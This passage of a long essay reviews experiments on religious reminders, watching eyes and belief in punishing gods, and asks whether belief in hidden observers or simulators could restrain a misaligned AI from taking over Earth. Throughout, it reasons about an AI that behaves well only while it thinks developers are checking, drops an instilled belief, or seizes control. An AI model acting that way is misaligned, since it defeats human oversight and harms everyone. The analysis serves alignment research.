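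The other method, Bayesian bias correction, considers eight scenarios, each combining one of four accounts of how results get published with either a real effect or no effect. It calculates how well each scenario explains the published results, estimates the effect under each, and averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more probable scenarios. For the same 25 studies, it found very strong evidence of a real effect and hardly any evidence of publication bias. For the full collection, which van Elk and colleagues counted as 92 studies, it found evidence of both publication bias and a real effect of around 0.3.

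The methods give different results because they handle the same pattern differently. PET-PEESE treats any tendency of small studies to have bigger effects as bias and removes all of it. That goes too far if the small studies had bigger effects for another reason, such as stronger reminders. PET-PEESE also has to extrapolate to a standard error of zero, well beyond most of the data. The average confidence interval in the full collection was 0.92 wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.23.

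The Bayesian method instead tests whether selection for publication could have produced these results by itself. If reminders did nothing, a long run of significant positive results would require a very large number of unpublished failures, so the method tends to favor a real effect. But researchers can also get significant results by adding participants until they reach significance, or by reporting only the outcomes that worked. A correction that models only selective publication may count those results as evidence of a real effect. The version that van Elk and colleagues used also assumed that the true effect is the same in every study, which is hard to believe when the reminders were as different as hidden words and visits to churches.

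Most of van Elk's team preferred the Bayesian method, which had found evidence that religious reminders have an effect. They nevertheless concluded that only large preregistered replications, not statistical corrections, could settle the question. They calculated that an experiment would need 766 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.18, whereas the 2007 experiments had 50 and 75.

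A later analysis by Billingsley and colleagues shows how PET-PEESE can go wrong. They pooled nine experiments that used implicit reminders and the dictator game, and the first line they fitted had an intercept of −0.45. Taken literally, that means religious words make people much stingier, which is implausible. The version with squared standard errors gave −0.13, not reliably different from zero. They then pooled only the three preregistered experiments, which need no correction, and got −0.07. The best current estimate of the effect of implicit reminders on giving in the dictator game is therefore about zero. For the wider collection of experiments, the dispute between the two corrections remains open.

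### Asking people openly to think about God

Billingsley and colleagues also tested explicit reminders. Some participants spent five minutes writing about their beliefs and feelings about God and their religion or, if they weren't religious, about what "the idea of God" meant to them. Others wrote about the things they had at home. Religious people who wrote about God gave about 6 cents more out of a dollar in the first experiment, and left the stranger about 6 cents better off in the second. The effects were 0.20 and 0.21 standard deviations.

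Neither result was significant on its own. The combined estimate was 0.21, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.27, which Billingsley and colleagues called a small but reliable effect. That interval is suspiciously narrow. The two estimates had standard errors of 0.17 and 0.16, so a standard calculation would give an interval from about −0.02 to 0.43. The published interval is narrower because of an adjustment that estimates precision from how closely the studies agree, and these two happened to agree almost exactly.

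Fewer usable participants wrote about God than about their belongings, with 88 against 152 in the first experiment and 103 against 148 in the second. If the people who gave up on the essay about God, or wrote too little, were less conscientious than those who finished it, the ones who remained might have been more generous anyway. Participants who wrote about God and were then asked to share money would also have had a fair idea of what the experimenter hoped to see, although Billingsley and colleagues excluded anyone who said they suspected a link.

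Larger experiments give stronger evidence that explicit reminders of God increase giving. In 2023 Michael Pasek and colleagues reported on 4,753 Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Jews in the United States, the Middle East and Fiji, who could share money with strangers from their own or another religious group. Participants who first thought about God gave 11% more. The increase was about 4% of the total sum at stake, or roughly 40 cents out of ten dollars, and it was the same for both kinds of stranger. This study is probably the best evidence that thinking about God can make believers more generous, and it is a good guide to the size of the effect.

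Large studies of believers have had mixed results. Van Elk and colleagues mention that their own preregistered study, with two large samples of highly religious Dutch and American participants, found no effect on helpful behaviour.

Reminders of religion can also do harm. Snell, Zuckerman and Le (2022), in *Does Religious Priming Induce Greater Prejudice?*, pooled 44 experiments with 11,330 participants and found that religious reminders slightly increased negative attitudes towards outsiders such as Muslims and LGBT people. The correlation was only 0.06, but in standard deviations the effect is about half the size of the generosity effects in this literature. The effect presumably depends on what people associate with their religion, such as a duty to strangers or God's disapproval of certain groups.

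### Eyes, Sundays and the call to prayer

If people behave better because they feel watched, then cues of being watched should work without a god. Shariff and Norenzayan cite an experiment by Haley and Fessler in which stylised eyespots on a computer background increased giving in the dictator game. They also cite a study by Bateson, Nettle and Roberts, who put a picture near the honesty box for tea and coffee at a university, showing eyes in some weeks and flowers in others. Staff paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes.

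Later work was much less encouraging about generosity. In 2017 Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses, one of how much people gave in front of artificial eyes and one of how many people gave anything. Neither found an effect. In 2019, however, Dear, Dutton and Fox found that antisocial behaviour such as littering was about a third less common where there were pictures of eyes. The two findings can both be right, because it may be easier to deter people from doing something they already know is wrong than to make them give away money they are free to keep. Sparing humanity looks more like refraining from harm than like giving to a stranger, so the littering studies are arguably the closer comparison, though a person gains far less by littering than an AI could gain by taking over the planet.

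When pictures of eyes do change people's behavior, the effect may not last. Sparks and Barclay found in 2013 that people gave more after seeing pictures of eyes briefly, but not after seeing them for longer. They described the eyes as a false cue, which people learn to ignore when no consequences follow.

Studies of religious reminders in daily life show a similar pattern. In 2010 Deepak Malhotra reported a field experiment on auctions for secular charities. Religious bidders were more likely than others to respond to an appeal to keep bidding "for charity", but only on days they attended their place of worship. In 2015 Erik Duhaime reported that shopkeepers in Marrakesh, when choosing between keeping money and giving it to charity, were more generous if they could hear the Islamic call to prayer.

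Both researchers measured behaviour close to the reminder, and Malhotra's effect was gone by the next ordinary weekday. In Benjamin Edelman's 2009 study of online pornography subscriptions, a smaller share of subscriptions began on Sundays in parts of the United States where more people attended religious services. But people there bought about as much overall as people elsewhere, so they seem to have put off their purchases to another day.

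A misaligned AI that behaved like this would be no safer in the long run than one that ignored observers completely. For humans to stay safe, the AI has to leave Earth's resources alone every day, and waiting until a reminder has passed would only delay the harm.

### A reminder is not evidence

A churchgoer who gives to charity on Sunday but not on Tuesday is equally confident on both days that God exists, but the belief is more on her mind on Sunday when she chooses whether to give.

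An optimizer doesn't work like this. The probability of a hidden observer enters its calculation whenever the observer could affect the outcome, and it has no reason to give that probability more weight on one day than on another. Only evidence should change it. If *W* means that someone is watching and *E* is whatever the AI has just seen, then

$$\frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(\text{not } W \mid E)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not } W)} \times \frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(E \mid \text{not } W)}$$

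Suppose the AI gives 5% credence to simulators who reward AIs for sparing people, and then comes across the word "divine" in a recipe. It would be just as likely to find that word in a world without such simulators, so the last fraction is 1 and its credence stays at 5%. If it instead sees something four times as likely to happen if the simulators exist, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 4 to 19, and its credence rises to about 17%. Under Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one, with no hostile observers to consider, that would change the AI's decision, because 17% is above the break-even credence of about 9%. A picture of eyes would raise its credence only if the AI were more likely to see such a picture in a world with these simulators.

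Some passing responses to a cue may be rational. Someone who glimpses a pair of eyes may briefly think that a person is there, and then see that it is a poster. A quick estimate followed by a correction would fit Sparks and Barclay's finding quite well. But this gives no reassurance about an AI, which would presumably correct such mistakes faster than we do. The explanation also can't apply to Sundays or scrambled sentences, since they give no information about whether anyone is watching.

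A few experiments try to give people new information. Shariff and Norenzayan describe two by Jesse Bering and colleagues. In one, three-year-olds who were told that an invisible agent called Princess Alice was in the room were less inclined to open a forbidden box. In the other, students who heard in passing that someone had seen the ghost of a dead graduate student in their testing room were less willing to cheat on a computer task. Telling people about a new observer comes closer to raising their credence that they are being watched than hiding the word "spirit" in a puzzle does. But we can't tell from the students' behaviour whether they thought a ghost slightly more likely than before or the story only made them uneasy. If it only made them uneasy, a similar story wouldn't change an optimizer's behaviour.

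It would also be a mistake to treat an optimizer as a believer who is constantly reminded of God. The longer exposures in the eye studies suggest that a constant reminder may soon lose its effect, and none of these experiments measures an agent that always takes a possible observer into account and never gets used to it. Such an agent might be far more restrained than any believer, or not restrained at all, depending on its credences and what it stands to gain, which experiments with reminders don't measure.

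A less perfect AI might never have considered that simulators might reward it, and reading one text that raised the possibility could change its plans. Matolcsi wrote partly for such an AI. But the text would be an argument, and if the AI accepted it, its behaviour should stay changed after the text was out of sight, unlike that of the bidders in Malhotra's auctions.

### Cues in a system trained on human text

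A real AI may not be an optimizer in this strict sense. Developers train language models on human writing, in which people who think of God or notice a camera often behave better afterward. A model could learn this association and might act more generously after a mention of God, even if it gave no credence to a god's existence. This would resemble Shariff and Norenzayan's second explanation, in which people act out the ideas that a word brings to mind. Experimenters can look for such responses by adding observer cues to a model's instructions.

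The failure of the scrambled sentences is not strong evidence against this, because a model learns from what people write, and people wrote about the fear of God for thousands of years before anyone ran these experiments. A model could have learned a stronger response than real people show, since stories in which a sinner remembers God and repents are more memorable than an average difference of 4% of the stake. It could also have learned to behave worse as well as better when reminded of God. Many characters in the same body of writing remember God and then punish unbelievers, and the results of Snell and colleagues suggest that such associations sometimes carry over into the behavior of models trained on it.

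Relying on a learned response of this kind would also be risky because the response would interfere with the AI's goals whenever a cue appeared. Developers who kept training the AI to pursue goals efficiently might accidentally remove the response. An AI able to inspect its own behaviour might notice that certain words made it give things away for no benefit, and correct for them. After a takeover, the AI would also have a good deal of control over which words it saw.

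### If reminders work only on believers

The evidence that reminders affect only believers is weaker than it looks. In Billingsley and colleagues' first experiment, writing about God raised gifts by about 6 cents among religious people and about 5 cents among non-religious people, but there were too few non-religious people to tell whether their increase was due to chance. In the second experiment, non-religious people gave about 5 cents less after writing about God. Neither experiment found a significant difference between the two groups' responses. The evidence for a difference comes mostly from the 2016 meta-analysis, and van Elk and colleagues thought the evidence on this point especially weak because even fewer studies had reported results for believers and non-believers separately.

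If the finding is nonetheless right, a reminder works by bringing to mind something a person already believes, so it can't do much for non-believers. An AI with no settled view about hidden observers would probably respond as they do, and reminding it that it might be in a simulation would have little effect. To get the believers' response, its developers would first have to give it the belief, and people usually acquire theirs by growing up among other believers.

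But "non-believer" covers a wide range of credences. Billingsley and colleagues counted people as non-religious if they called themselves atheist or agnostic and placed themselves below the middle of a seven-point scale of belief in God. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that God existed would almost certainly have been grouped with people who were sure there was no God. That difference can determine what an optimizer does, since 10% is just enough for it to accept Matolcsi's offer. People seem to treat a 10% chance of a watching god much as they treat no chance at all, at least when dividing ten dollars. If a trained AI has learned to treat small probabilities as people do, it will ignore the modest credence in simulators that the formal argument depends on. If it hasn't, the indifference of human non-believers is no reason to expect the same from the AI.

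## How people learn to believe in punishing gods, and whom the belief benefits

Reminder experiments change what people are thinking about without changing their beliefs. Anthropologists and psychologists have also tested whether people who believe in a more watchful and more punishing god treat strangers more fairly. They used coins, cups and dice to test this in fifteen societies, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, villagers in Vanuatu and Hindus in Mauritius.

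### Thirty coins, two cups and a die

Their main tool was the *random allocation game*. A player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a two-coloured die. One cup might belong to the player and the other to a stranger in a distant village who practises the same religion. The player silently chooses a cup and rolls the die. If it shows one colour, the coin should go into the chosen cup, and if it shows the other, the coin should go into the other cup. The player repeats this for every coin, and the researchers then give the coins in each cup to its owner.

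Only the player knows which cup they chose before a roll, so cheating can't be detected on any one coin, only in the totals. Each of an honest player's 30 coins has an even chance of going into the stranger's cup. That puts 15 there on average, but about one honest player in twenty will put in 10 or fewer by chance, so a researcher who finds 10 coins there can't conclude that the player cheated. If a hundred players average 13, however, luck is no longer a believable explanation. The researcher can then conclude that some of them cheated but can't identify them, as a god who knew their thoughts could.

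In 2016 Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues reported results from 591 people at eight sites. Players who thought of their god as more watchful and punishing showed less favouritism towards themselves and their own community when the other cup belonged to a distant fellow believer. Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, added 1,637 people and seven more societies, and had many of the new players divide ten coins in a dictator game. (In a study of whether people cheat in private, two research assistants at one site turned out to have faked their data. The team threw out all 72 participants.)

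At each site the researchers first interviewed about 20 people and picked one god who cared how people treat each other. After the games, players answered four yes-or-no questions about whether this god could and would watch and punish people. The average of the answers is a score *s* between 0 and 1. For the allocation game, Lang and colleagues modelled the probability *p* that a coin lands in the distant believer's cup as

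$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bs + \text{controls}$$

where *a* differs from site to site, so that the model compares people with others in the same place. When the other cup was the player's own, $e^b$ came out at 1.26. This means that going from the lowest score to the highest multiplies the odds by 1.26. Someone who would otherwise have left the stranger 13 coins out of 30 has odds of 13 to 17, and the higher odds correspond to 14.7 coins, which is nearly an honest 15. The confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 3 extra coins.

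The table gives the result for each pairing of cups, with 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio above 1, or a positive number of coins, means people who believe in a more watchful and punishing god put more in the second cup.

| First cup and second cup | Allocation game: odds ratio | Dictator game: extra coins out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Player, distant fellow believer | 1.26 (1.06 to 1.49) | 1.25 (0.25 to 2.24) |
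| Local, distant fellow believer | 1.22 (1.03 to 1.45) | 0.89 (0.07 to 1.70) |
| Player, outsider | 1.08 (0.79 to 1.49) | 1.23 (0.08 to 2.39) |
| Distant fellow believer, outsider | 0.90 (0.66 to 1.24) | −0.33 (−1.20 to 0.54) |

The effects for distant fellow believers are modest but fairly consistent. The money at stake in a session was about a day's wage.

### Which beliefs about a god matter

Players who thought their god rewarded people gave no more to distant believers than players who didn't, after adjusting for beliefs about whether the god punished and watched people. In the dictator game where players divided coins between themselves and a distant believer, the interval's upper limit was 0.15 of an extra coin. If an AI responded as these players did, Matolcsi's offer of ten planets would be the wrong kind of incentive. Such an AI would be nearly the opposite of the calculating AI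 that accepts offers and refuses to give in to threats.

It is harder to tell whether the god's watching or its punishing matters more. Lang and colleagues had planned to separate the two, but players' answers about watching varied too little. In *Gods are watching and so what?*, Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023) re-analysed the same data with different statistical models. They found that both beliefs generally predicted more coins for distant believers, though the breadth of the god's knowledge did so more clearly. All three studies use data from one project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be.

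Bendixen and colleagues mainly set out to test a third belief, that the god cares about morality. They used players' answers to an open question about what angers their god. Some listed theft or violence, and others listed things that don't directly harm other people. If moral concern matters, people who list mostly moral offences should play more fairly. Across more than a thousand players in each game, there was no reliable effect, even when counting only offences to do with sharing and exchange, which fit the games better. Results varied by site. Among the Hadza, in Huatasani in Peru, in Mauritius and on Yasawa in Fiji, people who listed only moral offences were about 5 percentage points more likely to put a coin in the distant cup than people who listed none, though the data there are also compatible with little or no difference. In the dictator game, however, Hadza players who listed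 only moral offences were more likely to give nothing.

One possible reason is that the researchers had already chosen gods who cared about conduct. They compared people who gave this concern more or less prominence, so the comparison can't show how people behave under a god who sees everything but doesn't mind theft. Such gods are easy to find. McKay and Whitehouse's review *Religion and Morality* cites the view that people in several classical traditions, including the Greek and Roman, generally thought their gods were uninterested in human morality. It also notes that in many traditions the gods mainly check that people perform rituals and sacrifices properly. In reply to some of this evidence, Bendixen and colleagues argue that spirits who punish moral offences are common even in small societies, and that older ethnographic databases often missed them.

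Players may have had only a general sense that someone was watching and would be angry if they behaved badly, rather than a list of divine rules in mind. Their community would long since have taught them what counts as behaving badly. If an AI optimizer believed in a powerful, punishing observer but had no idea what the observer wanted, the belief would give it no reason to choose one action over another. People hardly ever face that problem, because the neighbours who teach them that the god exists also teach them what it forbids.

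### What the correlation leaves open

Players described their gods after the games. Those who had just taken a few extra coins had a motive to remember their god as lenient, and those who had played honestly may have felt closer to a strict one. Honest people may also find strict gods more believable, or strict parents may have taught their children both to fear God and to follow rules. Lang and colleagues controlled for age, sex, number of children, material insecurity and how close players felt to each group of recipients, but had no measure of how players' parents had behaved.

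At some sites, the researchers also tried to test causation by reminding randomly chosen players of the god. These players gave distant believers no more than players in a control condition did. The researchers suggest that the control players were already splitting the money almost evenly, and that the labels on the cups, which mentioned religion, may have reminded everyone of the god.

Other teams disagree about the basic result. Bendixen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ge and colleagues, which used games between communities and found no clear link between believing in supernatural punishment and giving. Its title credits reputation instead of fear of divine punishment. Bendixen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Townsend and colleagues among the Ik of Uganda, in which reminding people that spirits might punish them led them to give more to a needy member of their own community.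 Because it was an experiment, it is better evidence of a cause, but one would also expect an Ik spirit to care about precisely this kind of help for a needy neighbour.

On balance, belief in a watchful, punishing god probably makes some people somewhat fairer, but it seems to move them only as far as an even split. Bendixen and colleagues noticed that the clearest positive effects of moral concern were at sites where people had been keeping well over their share, and they suspect that supernatural beliefs push people towards fairness without making them unusually generous. An AI that spares the Earth gives up something it could take. Whether this resembles an honest 15 coins or an extravagant gift depends on whether the AI thinks the Earth was ever humanity's share.

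### Fellow believers and outsiders

If belief in Big Gods spread because it helped believers cooperate with one another, as Norenzayan argues, it needn't have made them kinder to people of other faiths. Lang and colleagues therefore predicted that belief in a punishing god would not benefit outsiders, meaning people of another religion in a distant village. In the allocation game between oneself and an outsider, they found no reliable effect. But only 261 people contributed to that estimate, compared with 602 for distant believers, and its interval easily includes the 1.26 found for believers. In the dictator game, the estimate for outsiders was almost the same as for believers, but it was distinguishable from chance only when the model also accounted for how close players felt to the outsiders. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the benefit is limited to fellow believers. Belief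 in a stricter god was associated with giving outsiders more at Christian sites and less at other sites, which Lang and colleagues treat as a lead for later work.

The results for local gods, the lesser spirits that people at most sites also believed in, are more worrying. Players who rated a garden spirit or an ancestor as watchful and punishing had lower odds of leaving a coin for an outsider (odds ratio 0.76). This is one result among dozens and could be chance, but it is roughly what one would expect of a spirit that is tied to one place and doesn't care how its people treat outsiders.

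When experimenters ask people directly to think about God, the results have been more favorable to outsiders. In the largest such experiment, with 4,753 participants, Pasek, Shackleford and colleagues (2023, *Thinking About God Encourages Prosociality Toward Religious Outgroups*) paired religious Israeli Jews with Palestinian Muslims, Fijian Hindus with Fijian Christians, and American evangelicals with Muslims or atheists, among others. Participants divided money after being told to think carefully, and again later after being told to think about God. Gifts to outsiders and to fellow believers rose equally. Evangelicals increased their gifts to atheists by 8.4 percentage points and to Muslims by 4.6, so the increase didn't depend on the recipient believing in God.

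Everyone did the ordinary round first and the God round second. Pasek and colleagues chose this order because they doubted that people could stop thinking about God once they had started, and they cite earlier work in which the order made no difference. But participants who face the same choice twice, with only the mention of God added, can guess what the researchers hope to see. The wording also mattered. Among evangelicals, "think about God" raised giving by 4.2 points, while asking what God would want raised it by 9.1.

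People who gave more to their own group than to the other group before thinking about God still favoured their own afterwards, because their giving to both groups rose together.

Later experiments found similar effects. In *Thinking about God encourages intergroup prosociality even when conflict is salient* (2025), Fijian Christians and Hindus gave outsiders less after reflecting on conflict between their groups, but thinking about God raised their gifts by as much as it did for people who hadn't reflected on the conflict. *In Their God We Trust* (Pasek, Vishkin and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player sends money to a second, the amount triples on the way, and the second decides how much to return. In the United States, Israel and Fiji, players sent more when they knew that the second player would think about God first, even if it was a different religion's God. The second player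 also typically returned more after thinking about God.

Believers seem to think that God's concern extends beyond their own group. Preston and Ritter (2013), in *Different Effects of Religion and God on Prosociality*, asked 88 people at a university to imagine that two families needed help moving house, that only one of the families was joining their religious community, and that there was time to help only one. Seventy per cent thought their religious leader would want them to help the family that was joining, and 70% thought God would want them to help the other family. The most common reason a second group gave for God's preference was that the family might convert, followed by the idea that all people are equal in God's eyes. Preston and Ritter also found that questions about God and questions about religion shifted charitable gifts in opposite directions, but that result comes from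 about 70 people spread over six groups, too few to rely on.

### Would the AI's observer protect humans?

The evidence suggests that belief in punishing gods most reliably benefits people of the same faith, which gives some reason for pessimism about a misaligned AI. Humans and the AI would share no faith, and every "outsider" in these experiments was another human. The position of animals may be a closer parallel to ours. Most people who believe in an all-seeing God also eat meat without expecting punishment, since they think God permits it. The AI may likewise believe that its observer cares a great deal about how AIs treat each other but not about what happens to humans.

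The optimist replies that the important relationship is between the observer and humans, and that the AI's own loyalties may not matter much. If the observers are simulators descended from people like us, as in Matolcsi's scenario, then we are their relatives and the AI is the outsider. Believers can also attribute to God a concern for others that they don't fully share. In *Thinking About God Discourages Dehumanization of Religious Outgroups*, Smith, Pasek and colleagues had Christians and Jews rate how human other religious groups are, first in their own opinion and then in God's. Participants thought God would see these groups as more human than they did themselves. An AI that learned about gods from believers' writing would have read many times that the powerful judge cares about the weak and the stranger, and it might well apply that idea to a simulator.

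A misaligned AI might also assume that its simulators share its values. Preston and Ritter cite research in which people who are unsure what God thinks attribute their own moral views to him. This does little harm when the believer already disapproves of murder, but a paperclip maximizer that did the same would conclude that its simulators want paperclips. To the extent that believers favour outsiders because they may convert, that reason doesn't apply to the AI, which has nothing to convert us to.

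The optimist has the stronger argument if the AI's picture of its observer comes mostly from human religion and human descendants, and the pessimist does if the AI works out for itself who is likely to be running simulations. A more capable AI would presumably rely more on its own reasoning.

### How people come to believe

A child in southern India may hear a good deal about the Christian God and still grow up praying to Shiva. In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that learners guard against insincere speakers by checking whether they act in ways that would be foolish if they didn't believe what they said. He called such actions *credibility-enhancing displays*. *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy* gives the example of solar panels, which people are more likely to install when the person recommending them has put them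 on their own roof. A parent who fasts, gives money away or gets up early every week to pray gives children similar evidence of sincere belief in God. The children come to believe, and then perform the displays in front of their own children, so a demanding practice and an unprovable belief can sustain each other.

Ritual brings many of these displays together, so a child can see respected elders making them at the same time. It also lets the adults watch each other. People tend to trust atheists less than believers. In one experiment in Mauritius that Pasek and colleagues mention, religious markers made people trust members of their own group more and members of the other group less. So someone who openly stopped believing could lose business and friends even if no god punished them.

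Researchers have tested the first part of this account, that displays produce belief, against the idea that people believe in gods because they are good at *mentalizing*, or working out what others think and feel, and so readily imagine invisible minds. *Mentalizing skills do not differentiate believers from non-believers* (Maij, van Harreveld and colleagues, 2017) compared the two explanations in five studies with more than 67,000 participants from the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States. Believers and non-believers differed in how often they had seen credible religious acts while growing up. Scores on questionnaires about empathy and autistic traits didn't predict belief consistently across the three countries. According to the review *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, which discusses the same research, parents' displays were the strongest predictor, well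 ahead of thinking style and the tendency to detect agents.

Adults who believe may remember their parents as more devout than they really were. This is less of a concern in *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God*, a study of young Americans published in January 2026, because it followed families over time. How often parents took part in rituals was a stronger predictor of their children's belief in God than the family's material security. The study urges caution about reading this as cause and effect. Devout parents also talk about God, choose religious schools and pass on their genes.

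This evidence is about how people come to believe, while the allocation games measure how believers behave. None of these studies tested whether people who acquired the belief another way, such as by finding an argument convincing, would leave as many coins for a stranger. If they would, an AI would need only the belief to show the same restraint. But belief alone may have very little effect if the restraint comes from years of practising it among people who would notice a lapse.

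### Could training replace an upbringing?

A language model learns about gods from text, including more sermons, prayers, confessions and lives of martyrs than any human could read. It has no parents or congregation and has never seen anyone fast for a god, but the text might substitute for that experience. People also learn about martyrs mostly from stories, and a model that can predict how a devout character will respond to temptation when no other person is present has learned something about the connection between being watched and holding back.

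But a child usually sees one religion practised at close range, while the model has been trained on the claims of hundreds of incompatible religions and on atheists' arguments against them. If it learns to judge sincerity by conduct, as people do, it may dismiss the simulation hypothesis as casual talk, since almost nobody has given anything up for simulators. Matolcsi and others who promise to reward merciful AIs could make themselves more credible by keeping promises to existing AIs that require sacrifice, which would be a display in Henrich's sense.

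To establish that writing about gods can replace an upbringing for a model, someone would have to show that the model itself gives some credence to a hidden observer, not just that it can write as a person who does. That credence should stay roughly the same whichever character the model is playing. It should also affect what the model does in tasks that never mention gods or simulators, even when that sets back its goals. An allocation game could help test this by giving the model many small private choices that each look innocent but together reveal cheating, though a clever model might suspect that someone is adding them up.

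Further training looks more promising in one respect, because developers may not need to persuade the model. A child can decide not to believe its teacher, which is the problem Henrich's displays solve, but training changes a model's internal numbers directly. Developers could give a model thousands of consistent examples in which an observer sees everything and cares about people, as in Habdank's proposal for an ever-observed AI, and include none that teach a competing belief.

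Developers, however, can reward only behaviour they can see. A model might learn that an observer is always present, or it might learn to be careful whenever its developers could be checking, and both lessons produce the same behaviour throughout training. They lead to different behaviour when the AI becomes able to take control and has good reason to think that no human can stop it. So the developers would need evidence that the model's restraint survives when it is confident they aren't looking, after further training for other goals, and under its own scrutiny. An AI that realised its makers had given it a belief for their own benefit would have a strong reason to stop trusting that belief, and it would lack the family ties that can keep a doubting person in a religion.

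Developers who could pass all those tests could probably also train the AI to care about humans directly. Belief in an observer would then be useful mainly as a backup in case that training failed. It would be a weak backup, because the same methods would have produced both, and a flaw in those methods could easily affect both.

### Successful societies and a single AI

Even if societies with punishing gods grew larger and outlasted their rivals, it would not follow that fearing a watcher is a good policy that an intelligent AI would discover for itself. Bendixen and colleagues warn that much of the historical evidence comes from databases with large and systematic gaps.

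Suppose each member of a believing society gives up one coin by dealing honestly with strangers, and gains three because strangers deal honestly in return. Everyone ends up two coins ahead of people in a society where nobody is honest, so the believing society may well grow. But a believer who secretly cheats keeps his coin and still collects the three. The society's success is therefore evidence that the belief benefits the group, but not that honesty is each member's best choice. The belief may have spread because it keeps members from realising that they could gain by cheating. An AI that has taken over the world is in a worse position than the honest believers. It gives something up if it spares humans, and with no other members to benefit it, it gains something in return only if the observer exists and is willing to reward it.

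The analogy would fit better if several AIs shared power and needed each other's trust. In the trust games, players sent more money to someone who was about to think about God, and AIs might similarly prefer partners that act as if something were watching them. Humans would benefit only if harming them made an AI look untrustworthy to the other AIs.

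## Whether the restraint depends on fear

In the coin games, players who believed in a watchful, punishing god were somewhat fairer to distant strangers of their own religion. They may have feared the god, or they may have expected punishment without much feeling, the way a driver expects a parking ticket. The difference didn't matter to the people who received the coins. It matters for an AI because a machine can calculate that it will be punished but may not be able to fear the punishment.

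### Cheating under harsh and gentle gods

Most early studies had found no difference between religious and non-religious people in tests of cheating. Shariff and Norenzayan (2011), in *Mean Gods Make Good People*, suspected that these studies had measured the wrong belief, because believing in God might matter less than believing in a God who punishes.

The first study had 61 students. Each sat alone in a small room and added up 20 sets of ten numbers on a computer, without paper or a calculator. The experimenters said a glitch would make each answer appear after a few seconds unless the student pressed the space bar, and they asked everyone to press it as soon as a question came up. They counted it as cheating each time a student let the answer appear. Students did this on an average of 11 of the 20 questions, though the count would also have included students who were merely slow to press.

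The students then rated how well 14 words described their God or, if they didn't believe in God, their culture's idea of God. Seven were kind, such as "gentle" and "forgiving", and seven were harsh, such as "vengeful" and "terrifying". Shariff and Norenzayan subtracted the average kind rating from the average harsh one to score how harsh each student's God was.

Believers cheated as much as non-believers, but students who saw God as harsher cheated less. A rise of one standard deviation in the harshness score went with a fall of 0.26 standard deviations in cheating, a result only just distinguishable from chance.

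These students described God after the test, so cheating could have affected their answers, as in the coin games. In a second study, with 39 students, Shariff and Norenzayan asked about God in an online survey days before the test, and hid those questions among others about birth order and gender stereotypes. The relationship was stronger, at 0.58 standard deviations. Each extra point of harshness was associated with about 1.3 fewer instances of cheating, and the published standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 2.1.

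So cheating probably didn't cause the lenient views, but a strict upbringing could still explain both the belief in a harsh God and the honesty. Shariff and Norenzayan controlled for conscientiousness, sex, ethnicity and religious affiliation, but that is a lot of controls for 39 people.

More than a third of the students in the second study were atheists or agnostics, and atheists could hardly have feared a God they didn't believe in. If fear or expectation explains the result, the effect should be much stronger among believers. It was stronger among them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

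Later experiments addressed the problem of upbringing by assigning people to think about one kind of God or the other. In *Forgive Us Our Trespasses* (2017), DeBono, Shariff and colleagues had Christians read and write about a forgiving God, a punishing God, a forgiving human or a punishing human, and compared them with a control group. Those who wrote about a forgiving God stole more money in two experiments and cheated more on a maths task in a third. Since the forgiving-God group stood out, this is better evidence that a lenient God weakens restraint than that a harsh one strengthens it. Matolcsi's simulators are also fairly lenient, even towards an AI that refuses their deal.

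Billingsley and colleagues tested whether reminders of God had a larger effect on people who saw God as punishing and authoritarian. They found no significant difference, but they had too little data for this to count as evidence that there is none.

Comparisons between countries show a similar pattern. *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, which followed *Mean Gods*, associates belief in hell with less crime and belief in heaven with more. According to PsyPost's *Believing in hell is linked to fewer casual sexual encounters, study finds*, countries where more people believe in hell have less casual sex and less infidelity, after adjusting for wealth, inequality and gender equality. People in those countries still want casual sex about as much as people elsewhere. One would hope for similar restraint from a misaligned AI, which would keep its bad goals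 but not act on them. PsyPost's article attributes the restraint to fear of supernatural punishment, but a survey of countries can't establish that, since places where many people believe in hell probably also have watchful neighbours.

### Fear or a calm expectation

The two explanations predict different behaviour. If people hold back because they calmly expect punishment, their restraint should depend on how likely and how severe they think it is, and should be just as strong when they are relaxed. If they hold back out of fear, a vivid but unlikely hell might restrain them more than a dull but almost certain penalty, and anything that calmed them would weaken the effect.

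In *The Emotional Toll of Hell*, participants who wrote about hell reported more fear and sadness than those who wrote about heaven or a neutral topic. If the three groups were about equal in size, the gap in fear was roughly a third of a standard deviation. The experiment measured how people felt, but not whether the frightened participants behaved better.

The second cheating study did measure both. After the maths task, the 39 students filled in a questionnaire about their emotions, and none of the emotions it covered, including guilt and shame, was significantly related to cheating. This is weak evidence against the fear explanation. It would be stronger if the students had answered while they were tempted to cheat, because those who had resisted out of fear of God no longer had a reason to be afraid after the task.

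None of these studies distinguishes between the two explanations. To do that, an experiment would have to change people's fear without changing their beliefs about punishment, or the reverse, and then give them a chance to cheat.

Restraint might also come from fear that a person felt years earlier. A child terrified of hell may learn not to steal, and as an adult may still not steal, without feeling afraid or considering the odds of punishment. An AI wouldn't need fear to show that kind of restraint, but it would need training that had the same effect.

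Feelings other than fear may matter too. *The new trinity of religious moral character* discusses awe, respect and gratitude alongside fear as motives for religious people's good conduct. *The Influence of Divine Rewards and Punishments on Religious Prosociality* describes an experiment in which words about reward, whether religious ("salvation") or secular ("applause"), increased giving in the dictator game more than neutral words did. The review attributes this to people anticipating a reward, but allows that pleasant words may just have improved their mood, an ambiguity similar to the one in the evidence on punishments.

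*Religion and Morality* describes a study in which subliminal religious words made some participants more willing to punish other players for unfair offers, at their own expense. Only people who had previously given money to a religious organisation reacted this way. Fear for themselves seems unlikely to explain this, unless they thought God would punish them for letting someone else off.

### People who feel less fear

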